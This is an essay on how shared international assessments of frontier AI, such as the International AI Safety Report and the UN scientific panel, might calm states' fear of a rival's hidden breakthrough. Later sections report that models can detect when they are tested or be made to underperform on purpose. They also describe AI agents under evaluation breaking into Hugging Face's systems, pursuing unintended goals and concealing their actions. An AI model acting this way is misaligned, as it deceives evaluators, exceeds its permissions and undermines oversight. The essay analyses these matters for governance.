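# Shared international assessments of frontier AI progress and the fear of a hidden breakthrough

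## Why states might fear a hidden AI breakthrough

A shared assessment of AI is a report on the state of the technology that experts from several countries, including rivals, produce or review as a common reference for governments. Examples include the International AI Safety Report and the work of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, and researchers have proposed others. These assessments mainly cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them.

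Governments competing in AI can misjudge how far a rival has come, which is one reason to want a shared assessment. The United States and China are the leading competitors, and neither can see everything that goes on in the other's laboratories. Each therefore has some reason to fear a hidden breakthrough, a large advance in AI that a state or company has made without its rivals knowing. That fear might lead a government to speed up its own programme, or move against its rival's, in response to an advance that never happened. Nuclear strategists studied how this kind of fear reinforces itself long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

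### The householder and the burglar

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could still frighten each other into war. The paper became a chapter of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published 1960). The chapter opens with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave, but the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and fire first. Or the burglar may think the householder expects to be shot at and so has a reason to fire, which gives the burglar a reason to fire too. This reasoning can continue indefinitely, and either of them could honestly plead self-defence.

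Schelling built a small game to test whether this spiral would trap rational players. Each side scores 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it alone attacks, −0.5 if it alone is attacked, and 0 if both attack at once. Peace is the best result for both, so two players who trust each other's reasoning don't attack. Schelling then added a known probability, P, that a player attacks anyway, through an accident, through madness, or because it secretly prefers war. If P is 0.2 for both sides and the opponent means to hold back, holding back has an expected value of 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so peace is stable. If P is 0.8, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. In general, peace is stable as long as P is below 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack. Here h is 0.5, so the threshold is also 0.5.

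Oddly, this result contains no spiral. Below the tipping point, second-guessing adds nothing to the danger, because both players can see that the basic risk is too small to make either of them shoot. Above it, they attack immediately. Schelling produced a spiral only by changing how the players respond. If fear makes people more likely to fire without deciding to, each player's nervousness increases the other's. A government that fires only by deliberate decision can behave the same way if it relies on an imperfect warning system, which may mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull. As the government grows more worried, it reacts to weaker evidence, and so becomes more likely to go to war over a false alarm. Its rival notices and does the same. Depending on the numbers, these adjustments either level off or keep growing.

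Schelling also pointed out in a footnote that a side can gain by improving its enemy's warning system at its own expense, much as one of two distrustful partners might buy the other a padlock for their common vault. This reasoning is nearly the whole case for a shared assessment. The same footnote describes an exception, in which a player values winning above peace (h greater than 1) and can count on surprise. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other player does, so reassurance is useless.

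### Misreading a rival

The security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950, is a slower and more common problem than an armed standoff, which most rivalries never reach. When one state takes measures for its own safety, it leaves other states less safe, and they respond with measures of their own. Everybody ends up worse off, even though nobody wanted a fight.

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis argued that leaders tend to fit new information into what they already believe, so they read an ambiguous report about a distrusted rival as further proof of its hostility. They mistake accidents and quarrels between departments for deliberate plans. Because they know they mean no harm, they assume the rival knows it too, and they take its alarm as a sign of bad intent. Jervis accepted that suspicion is sometimes right, since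 conciliation can invite aggression from a state bent on expansion, and leaders often cannot tell which sort of rival they face. Here, a misperception is a wrong belief about a rival's capabilities or intentions that affects what a state does.

### The missile gap

The United States acted on such a belief between 1957 and 1961. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could reach America, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. US intelligence agencies had to estimate how many missiles would follow, and a 1968 talking paper by the analyst Howard Stoertz, included in the CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970), lists their forecasts. In December 1957 they judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they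 forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 they cut their estimate of the current number to between 10 and 25, in a document the State Department has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Even that was somewhat high. According to a later estimate in the State Department's published records, the Soviet Union had deployed its first-generation ICBM at one complex, with four launchers.

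Sherman Kent, a senior CIA estimator, explained in a draft briefing note of February 1961 that the agencies knew much more about what the missile could do than about how many had been built or deployed. American monitoring had caught virtually every successful test flight, but the agencies had only fragments of evidence on production and deployment. Kent would have preferred to give no numbers, but the threat was too grave to say nothing. The agencies also reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not show a lack of deployment. That was a fair rule for a closed country, but it left almost no basis for limiting the estimates.

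*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA history of the missile gap, adds two causes: Soviet boasting and the interests of the American armed services. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, declared in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. The American services had much the same evidence, because the agencies shared it, but their forecasts in a 1960 estimate differed widely. The Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large threat, expected about 200.

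Meanwhile, after the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. It deployed its first ICBM unit in 1959 and steadily deployed more, so by 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the missile gap was in America's favour. The forecasts were only partly to blame for this buildup. Stoertz held that they contributed to the crisis without causing it, since the Soviet tests and Sputnik had alarmed politicians and the public as well as analysts. The agencies did not publish their estimates themselves; the administration's critics and defenders made individual conclusions public.

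Photography ended the scare. In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane, and in the spring of 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The agencies still did not revise their estimate until September, because proving that there were few missiles required pictures of every likely site, while a single picture could prove that there were some. Even then, they claimed good coverage of only somewhat more than half of the likeliest areas, and the head of Air Force intelligence dissented, maintaining that there were about 50 launchers.

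### Four things a rival could hide

AI offers even less to photograph. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often measure the wrong thing. Two governments could therefore look at the same balance of power and each expect to win. They might miss at least four kinds of breakthrough, which leave very different traces.

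A new training method is the hardest kind of AI breakthrough to detect, because it may amount to a few pages of mathematics and some code. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model developed with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than American companies used for theirs. Its developers partly credited better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A count of DeepSeek's chips would not have warned them. A surprise like this can also lead states to overestimate their rivals later. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes the panic after R1 alongside evidence that Western observers have historically overestimated Chinese AI.

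An unreleased model is an AI system that its developer uses or tests internally but has not offered to the public. Outsiders judge a laboratory largely by its products, so their knowledge of its progress dates from its last release. How outdated that knowledge is depends on the company, which may hold a model back because of safety or cost, or to keep an advantage.

When AI speeds up AI research, the hidden breakthrough is a faster rate of progress. Better systems help engineers build still better ones, and the cycle repeats. Rendall and colleagues think the crucial role of AI coding agents in today's AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this loop. A laboratory where the loop had started might look ordinary from outside while its lead grew every month.

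A secret computing site is the closest AI equivalent of a hidden missile base. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that relies on finding such sites. They argue that frontier development needs thousands of specialised chips, which draw power and come through a concentrated supply chain. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and think a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, would probably be too large to keep secret. Both arguments are weakest when a secret site uses a secret method. Models trained with a fixed amount of computing become more capable as algorithms improve, so a good enough method would shrink the site that a government has to find.

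Khrushchev wanted to look stronger than he was, but a government ahead in AI might want to look weaker to avoid sabotage. The AI Frontiers commentary predicts disinformation for this purpose. If that happens, a rival's claim to have made only modest progress will not reassure other governments.

### What a frightened government might do

The easiest response to this fear is to race. In 2024, without a hidden breakthrough to prompt it, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as capable people. Racing tempts governments and companies to cut safety work. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, several scientists on the original Manhattan Project came to believe that wrong assessments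 of German and Soviet progress had driven the project's lack of caution. The project had accepted, for example, a small risk that the first bomb test would ignite the atmosphere.

A bolder government might turn to sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have set out a doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would disable any rival project that looked like a bid for sole control of superintelligence. The AI Frontiers commentary describes how this could misfire in a hypothetical case where American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that it is surging ahead, and activate their sabotage plans. The doctrine would also fail to deter a real advance that rivals did not detect. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that there is no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack,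 and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the assumption that great powers would recognise the critical threshold in time. Under those conditions, the burglar's reasoning applies again, because a state that expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close has a reason to attack first.

The last danger is preventive attack, which differs a little from Schelling's problem. His gunmen fear a shot in the next second, whereas a preventive war aims to stop a rival from becoming too strong later. Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing implies this danger. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, above all by undermining other countries' nuclear deterrents, and that states understand this and put survival first. On those assumptions, a rival's project threatens a state's existence,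 and a limited strike on data centres or chip factories may look better than permanent subjection, even at some risk of nuclear war. The conclusion does not follow if the threatened state does not grasp the stakes, does not know of the project, or thinks it can still win. The argument is also deliberately conditional, since Katzke and Futerman borrow their premises from the advocates of racing and do not defend them.

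Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack is unlikely. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and will probably dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either Washington or Beijing attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they do not rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might make a state willing to take a similar risk. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and puts the probability of war low in absolute terms. It finds that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

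For now, complacency seems the better prediction, but it protects only until leaders take the technology seriously. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants who thought AGI would favour whoever got it first called for a more aggressive American response. In August 2026, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, urged policymakers to rehearse when and how the United States might intervene to stop China. A shared assessment could itself end the complacency if it reported fast progress and leaders believed it. Going to war takes far more conviction than racing or skimping on safety, which a government can do on a suspicion, so racing and skimping on safety are the likelier harms from a false alarm.

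Strategists who accept the danger disagree about the remedy. Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that faster development could improve stability by shortening the ambiguous period before AGI, when states might miscalculate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead propose making the United States resilient however fast AI develops. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how Washington might convince adversaries that it would not use an AI advantage to dominate them. It suggests that their confidence might need to last only until the strategic situation changed.

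A shared assessment can change only what rivals believe about each other's capabilities. Whether that is enough to stop a race depends on why they are racing. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. News that the other side is not racing would then remove the reason to race. If instead each side would rather win than see both hold back, the same news would be a chance to get ahead.

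### Assessment, intelligence and verification

If a rumour spread that a Chinese laboratory had trained an extraordinary model at an undeclared site, Washington would turn first to national intelligence. This is what one government finds out about another by its own means and usually keeps secret. The missile estimates were an example. Even excellent national intelligence may reassure nobody outside the government that gathered it, because that government will not reveal its sources.

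Verification means checking a specific claim or commitment against evidence the other side cannot easily fake. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and give inspectors physical access to chips. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s (a leading AI chip) or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could then check whether the laboratory had broken the rule, but only after China had accepted both the rule and the inspectors. The draft also counts on national spy agencies to help locate chips.

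In a shared assessment, experts from both countries and elsewhere would report publicly what the evidence supports about the state of AI, and how sure they are. This requires no treaty and no right to enter facilities, but the experts can use only public information and what companies and governments choose to give them.

A shared assessment can calm anyone only if it meets four conditions. First, the evidence must exist. Before August 1960, even honest analysts could not settle the missile question because nobody had the necessary satellite pictures. Second, the authors must see the evidence. Soviet generals knew about the trouble with their missile, but this didn't help the Americans until Penkovsky passed it on. Third, the rival must believe the authors. In 1961, the US Air Force would not accept the new missile count even from its own country's agencies. Fourth, the belief must change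 a decision, as the corrected missile estimates did when they gave American planners a new basis for buying weapons in 1962 and 1963.

Schelling's arithmetic suggests that a report can easily lower a government's estimate of the danger without changing what the government does. If the government attacks only when its estimate is above one half, it would hold back at 0.3 anyway, so a report that lowers the estimate to 0.1 makes no difference. Nor does one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6, because the government would still attack. The report changes the decision only if it brings the estimate from above one half to below it, say from 0.6 to 0.4.

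## How the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel reach their findings

Two shared assessments of AI already exist. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a British summit in 2023, and the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN panel, in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Both summarise research that others have done and make no policy recommendations. They differ mainly in who picks the authors and who settles the final wording, both of which matter to a government deciding whether to believe a reassuring finding about its rival.

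### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and asked for a common account of the evidence on advanced AI. The UK commissioned Bengio to produce it. An interim version followed in May 2024 and a full one in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024, since updated). In its press release for the January launch, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the UK government named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the inspiration. The resemblance is limited because governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line but have no such power over this report. In October and November 2025 Bengio's team issued two short updates, one on capabilities and one on safeguards and risk management.

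The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. Unlike the first, it omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm and concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This narrower focus makes it more useful to a government worried about a rival's most advanced systems.

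The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for the first report, which let the Chair choose the writers and decide the scope. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, most of them at Western universities, research institutes and think tanks. One works at Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, and two of the senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are at Tsinghua University. Both American and Chinese scientists have worked on the report, though in very unequal numbers.

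The International AI Safety Report reviews existing studies and includes no new experiments. Its 2024 procedures let the writers use work that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for review. Sources must be of high quality, but the procedures do not define "high quality," so the writers have to judge it themselves.

Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to the senior advisers, to companies and civil society groups, and to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Nominees have included Canada's chief science adviser and a computing professor at the University of São Paulo. The 2026 list of nominators includes China but not the United States. The 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese companies.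 American developers could therefore correct mistakes about their own systems, but the review lacked comments from the Chinese developers that a worried official in Washington would most like to hear from.

None of these reviewers can insist on a change. The Expert Advisory Panel gave only technical feedback, which the writers used where they thought it appropriate. Under the 2024 procedures, which covered only the first report, the Chair was to seek agreement among the panel and decide alone if that failed. A member who still objected could have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. The 2026 edition describes a slightly different arrangement, in which the writers jointly have full discretion over the content and the Chair is ultimately responsible for it.

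This keeps governments from weakening the text, but it also leaves them free to ignore it. A government can nominate an expert, read the drafts and then reject the conclusions, because the report is not presented as the view of the governments that supported it. The nominees are the best way for the report to reach those governments. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* list of members asks them to promote the findings at home, where they can also vouch for how the writers handled criticism.

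The 2024 procedures require the writers to state where experts agree and to explain where and why they disagree. In a passage of the interim report quoted by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the experts "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about what general-purpose AI can do and how dangerous it is. The 2026 edition describes several possible paths for AI progress between now and 2030, drawing on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute. Progress could slow or level off if data or energy runs short, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. In their summary, Bengio and colleagues call all of these paths plausible and do not rank them. That is probably the honest answer, but it would not calm a government that fears runaway progress, because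 the report treats that as plausible too.

### The UN panel

In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, governments promised to create the UN panel. The General Assembly did so on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in which governments discuss what to do about the panel's findings. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the panel must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It may also issue short thematic briefs when it sees fit, and update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

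The UN advertised for panel members in the autumn of 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 people based on their expertise, while also considering governments' nominations and the balance of disciplines, regions and sexes. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three-year terms. No more than two members share a nationality, and the United States and China have two each. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other outside source.

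The UN panel worked very fast. It first met on 3 March 2026, when it elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. After a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 by video, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July. According to the UN's automatic transcript of the launch, Ressa said that the members had written it in about a month and a half, using data that ran to May. The panel was to consult widely with outside experts afterwards. The report needed a little more checking. For instance, its summary compares American jobs in 2018 with those of 1945, but the body gives the earlier year as 1940.

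UN staff and researchers from the United Nations University helped with the drafting, and the researchers answered to the panel on substance. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, contributed money or services. Nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings.

The members publish what they broadly agree on. No member has to endorse every point, and the preliminary report does not specify how many objections would remove a finding. Ressa called the result the floor of the members' concern, and said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. The findings are hard to dismiss as a rival's propaganda because nationals of the United States, China, Russia and Iran all signed up to the report. But the first evidence of a hidden breakthrough would probably be fragmentary and disputed, and 40 people negotiating a common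 text tend to leave such evidence out.

Consensus can also make the language vague. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (*Tech Policy Press*, 2026), Salvaggio objected to the report's definition of AI, which describes systems that perceive, learn and act but does not mention the people who build them. Salvaggio traced this wording through earlier OECD and European Union definitions, and argued that an attempt at neutrality had become political because it hid who was responsible. The criticism fits the definition better than the report as a whole, which has a section on the handful of companies that control frontier development.

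Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel aims to inform policy without prescribing it. At the launch, a reporter asked why it had not recommended an international body to test new models before release. Both co-chairs replied that recommendations were not their job, and Ressa said this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. The panel does not always follow this rule. In its chapter on human rights and democracy, it says the most urgent shift required is from moderating content to regulating the design of AI systems, which most readers would take as a recommendation.

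The panel plans to follow its preliminary report with a "first comprehensive report" in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 2023 Bletchley summit; UK commission | General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) |
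| Who picks the authors | The Chair | The Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints |
| Authors | More than 30 writers, with over 100 experts contributing | 40 members |
| Evidence | Existing research, including work without peer review | Existing research, including company documents |
| Review | Nominees of over 30 countries and organisations, senior advisers, companies, civil society | Members themselves; wider consultation after the preliminary report |
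| Last word | The writers, with the Chair ultimately responsible | The members, by broad consensus |
| Dissent | Footnote or appendix (2024 procedures) | No individual dissents in the preliminary report |
| Frequency | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between | Annual report, with thematic briefs as needed |
| Policy recommendations | None | None, by mandate |
| Military AI | No explicit exclusion in the 2024 procedures | Excluded |

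Besides Bengio, the two bodies share Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The panel also cites that report for some of its central points, including the "evidence dilemma", the problem that governments may act too early on weak evidence or wait for proof until it is too late. A sceptical government should therefore give agreement between the two bodies rather less weight than two independent findings.

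### What they report about AI progress

Both bodies find that AI is improving quickly and unevenly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that would take a person about half an hour. A year earlier, the limit had been under ten minutes. The best systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet they still had trouble counting objects in a picture or recovering from simple mistakes in long tasks.

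Much of the improvement came from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power to work through a problem before answering. If a rival laboratory can make an existing model much better without another large training run, outsiders who watch only for such runs will miss some of its progress.

The UN panel's July figures are more dramatic. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be very hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel also cites research on time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons for certain software tasks have been doubling every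 four to seven months.

The panel also looked for signs that AI was speeding up AI research. In one set of research engineering tests, AI agents did better than human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. Developers were reportedly using AI to write 75% of their new code. The panel treated the test results as a minimum because models had improved since the tests.

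These numbers go out of date quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with the panel's 45%. The comparison is rough because the model could use tools, but a government relying on the July report would by then have had a badly outdated picture of the frontier. An annual report can establish a trend, but governments would have to rely on the thematic briefs or other sources to learn of a sudden jump.

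Panel members can also state the findings more strongly in speech than the report does in writing. The preliminary report describes progress as rapid, accelerating in some areas and "potentially accelerating" overall. At the launch, Ressa said without qualification that the pace was accelerating. Bengio was more careful, telling reporters that there was no evidence of a plateau but that companies could still hit a wall the following month. Ministers are more likely to hear a headline than to read the chapter on capabilities, so even a careful panel could alarm them more than its evidence justifies.

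The panel compares countries by their computing power and the number of notable models they produce. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Neither government can determine from these figures how capable the other's best system is, and the panel does not try to estimate that. When an Indian journalist asked how India was doing, Bengio replied that the report was global and did not look at particular countries.

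A Chinese reader might also notice that the panel took its main capability figures from Epoch AI, METR and Scale AI, all American organisations, and its count of models from Stanford University. The panel's members come from every region, but they depend on American measurements. Those measurements may still be right, and Chinese experts could check much of the underlying data because it is public. But an official in Beijing who distrusts American data has little reason to trust it more because a UN body has repeated it.

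### What they cannot know

Frontier developers have far more access to their own systems than anyone else does. The UN panel notes that these companies largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mainly get the results developers choose to share. The panel has no power to ask for more. Its examples of evidence gaps include productivity, jobs, environmental impact and the supply chain, but not the abilities of unreleased models, which is the gap that matters most to a government afraid of a hidden breakthrough.

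Even when outside experts can test a model, the results may mislead them. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, which would inflate its score. When all the best models score nearly full marks, the test can no longer show which of them is ahead. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues warned in February that this had become more common, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. The UN panel adds that people could instruct a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. A government or company could do this to make its rivals underestimate it.

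The UN panel cannot examine secret military projects because Resolution 79/325 limits its work to the non-military domain. The panel interprets this limit as excluding even the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where that concerns the military. Much of what rivals fear from a breakthrough is military advantage, and while the panel can describe the general-purpose models that an army might adapt, it cannot assess what the army has done with them.

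A laboratory whose AI had begun to speed up its own research would pose a similar problem, because the best evidence would be inside the company, out of the panel's reach. At the launch, Bengio said that companies were already using unreleased models to write code for the next ones. Some people in those companies thought that AI capable of redesigning itself might be 18 months or two years away. Bengio took no position on whether they were right.

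The FAQ nevertheless calls the panel an early-warning system. Its first thematic brief, dated 21 September 2026, gives some idea of how much warning it can provide. The brief followed an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident combined a goal the developers had not intended, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

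The panel chose the subject as events unfolded, since the July report had not listed it among the likely topics. It separated what had happened from what might happen. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems would stay controllable. This was a quick and useful response to an event that was already public. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own network and the company had said nothing, the panel would have had nothing to analyse.

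### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

The strongest doubts about the panel concern its members' other jobs. Tony Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026) that four of the 40 members hold their main posts at large American technology companies. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that governments widely agreed that the panel needed to be protected from the industry. Companies already pay for much AI research, and their funding steers it towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society.

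One argument for including such people is that they know things about frontier AI that academics do not. But an employee might know of an unreleased advance and be barred by contract from mentioning it. The panel would then publish a report that omitted something one of its members knew, and readers in Beijing would have no way to tell. A member who knew of a secret Chinese project would be in the same position. The limit of two members per nationality doesn't help much, because it doesn't restrict how many members share an employer.

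A second complaint is about money. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The allegation came four days after the panel criticised current training methods and safeguards in its brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The brief is some evidence that the panel is willing to embarrass the industry, but not that its members would be equally frank about every company.

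The panel guards against conflicts of interest mainly by requiring members to declare any financial, professional or personal interest that could create one. Someone must still decide when a declared interest should keep a member out of a discussion. Oweke notes that the resolution did not say how the panel should set its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a meeting of all member governments settles such matters, including the policy on conflicts of interest. The governments that created the UN panel could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text. The International AI Safety Report started out better in this respect because, although it gave one person a great deal of power, the rules for using that power were public.

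Governments also wanted to limit the UN's role, because UN agencies compete for AI work and funding. Oweke writes that they were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates it anyway, with staff from other agencies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the secretariat only supports the members and does not direct their scientific work.

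The panel's distance from governments was deliberate. During the negotiations, developing countries asked for a modest role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Bengio defended the outcome at the launch, arguing that scientists should establish what is true and governments should then argue about what they want, because mixing the two distorts the truth. People who had watched governments wrangle over the IPCC's summaries had advised the panel to keep the two tasks separate.

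The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had suggested a compromise, under which an advisory council could amend the annual report, with a two-thirds majority for each change, before approving the whole text. This was meant to give governments a stake in the findings. It would also have allowed a large enough group of them to soften a conclusion they disliked, which Bengio wanted to avoid.

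The better design depends on what a rival doubts. Keeping governments out of the drafting helps if Chinese officials suspect that Washington has shaped the text, but not if they distrust the authors' employers or the American data. In that case, a right to question the draft might reassure them more. Under the present design, governments discuss the findings only after publication, at the Global Dialogue, and no government has to say whether it accepts them.

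## Proposals for an IPCC-style panel or an AI observatory

Governments must agree on the main findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) before they are published, which gives governments a stake in the text. Since 2023, researchers and technology executives have proposed several AI bodies based partly on the IPCC. They admire its authority, but few of them would require governments to agree on the findings.

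### How the IPCC works

The UN set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments belong to it. Its main reports cover the physical science of climate change, its effects, and ways to limit it. *Governmental Approval*, based on De Pryck's eight years of watching IPCC meetings, describes how governments shape these reports. They first decide whether to commission a report and when it should appear. They then approve a chapter outline, and already argue over wording at this stage. Oil-producing countries, for instance, have opposed references to "fossil fuel".

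Scientists write the report itself. Governments and other organisations nominate them, and a bureau of experts chooses among the nominees. According to *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025), the last full cycle ran from 2015 to 2023 and involved more than 700 chosen authors and thousands of reviewers. Experts and governments comment on the drafts, and the authors answer every comment in writing (IPCC fact sheet, 2024).

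Government delegates then meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most ministers see. They go through it line by line while the authors judge whether each requested change fits the evidence. If many delegates object to a sentence, they negotiate it in a separate room, with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence passes when nobody asks to speak. If they cannot agree, the delegates can record the objection or delete the sentence. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without negotiating the wording, as the IPCC (2024) explains in a second fact sheet.

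The authors also have some power. When governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from one report, the authors threatened to resign, and the delegates reached a compromise the next day.

An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That is far too slow for AI. If time horizons kept doubling every seven months, the slower of the rates that the UN panel cited, they would grow about a thousandfold in six years. But the approval meeting takes only a week, or two when delegates meet online. Planning, drafting and review fill the rest of the cycle. Governments could therefore approve a short text on AI every year if they could agree on its contents.

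### What approval buys and what it costs

Governments find it hard to disown a text they have approved. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that all the world's governments had approved its latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". Buck and colleagues note that negotiators at UN climate talks don't usually question a summary that their governments have approved. If Washington and Beijing had both approved a statement that the evidence showed no sudden jump in AI progress in either country, an official in either capital would find it harder to justify a crash programme by claiming the opposite.

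A government could still disown an assessment it had helped approve. In 2018 the United States joined in approving the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, then added a statement to the meeting's record saying that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the next UN climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report. A government worried about a rival's AI could disown an assessment even more easily, by saying that it had secret intelligence the authors had not seen.

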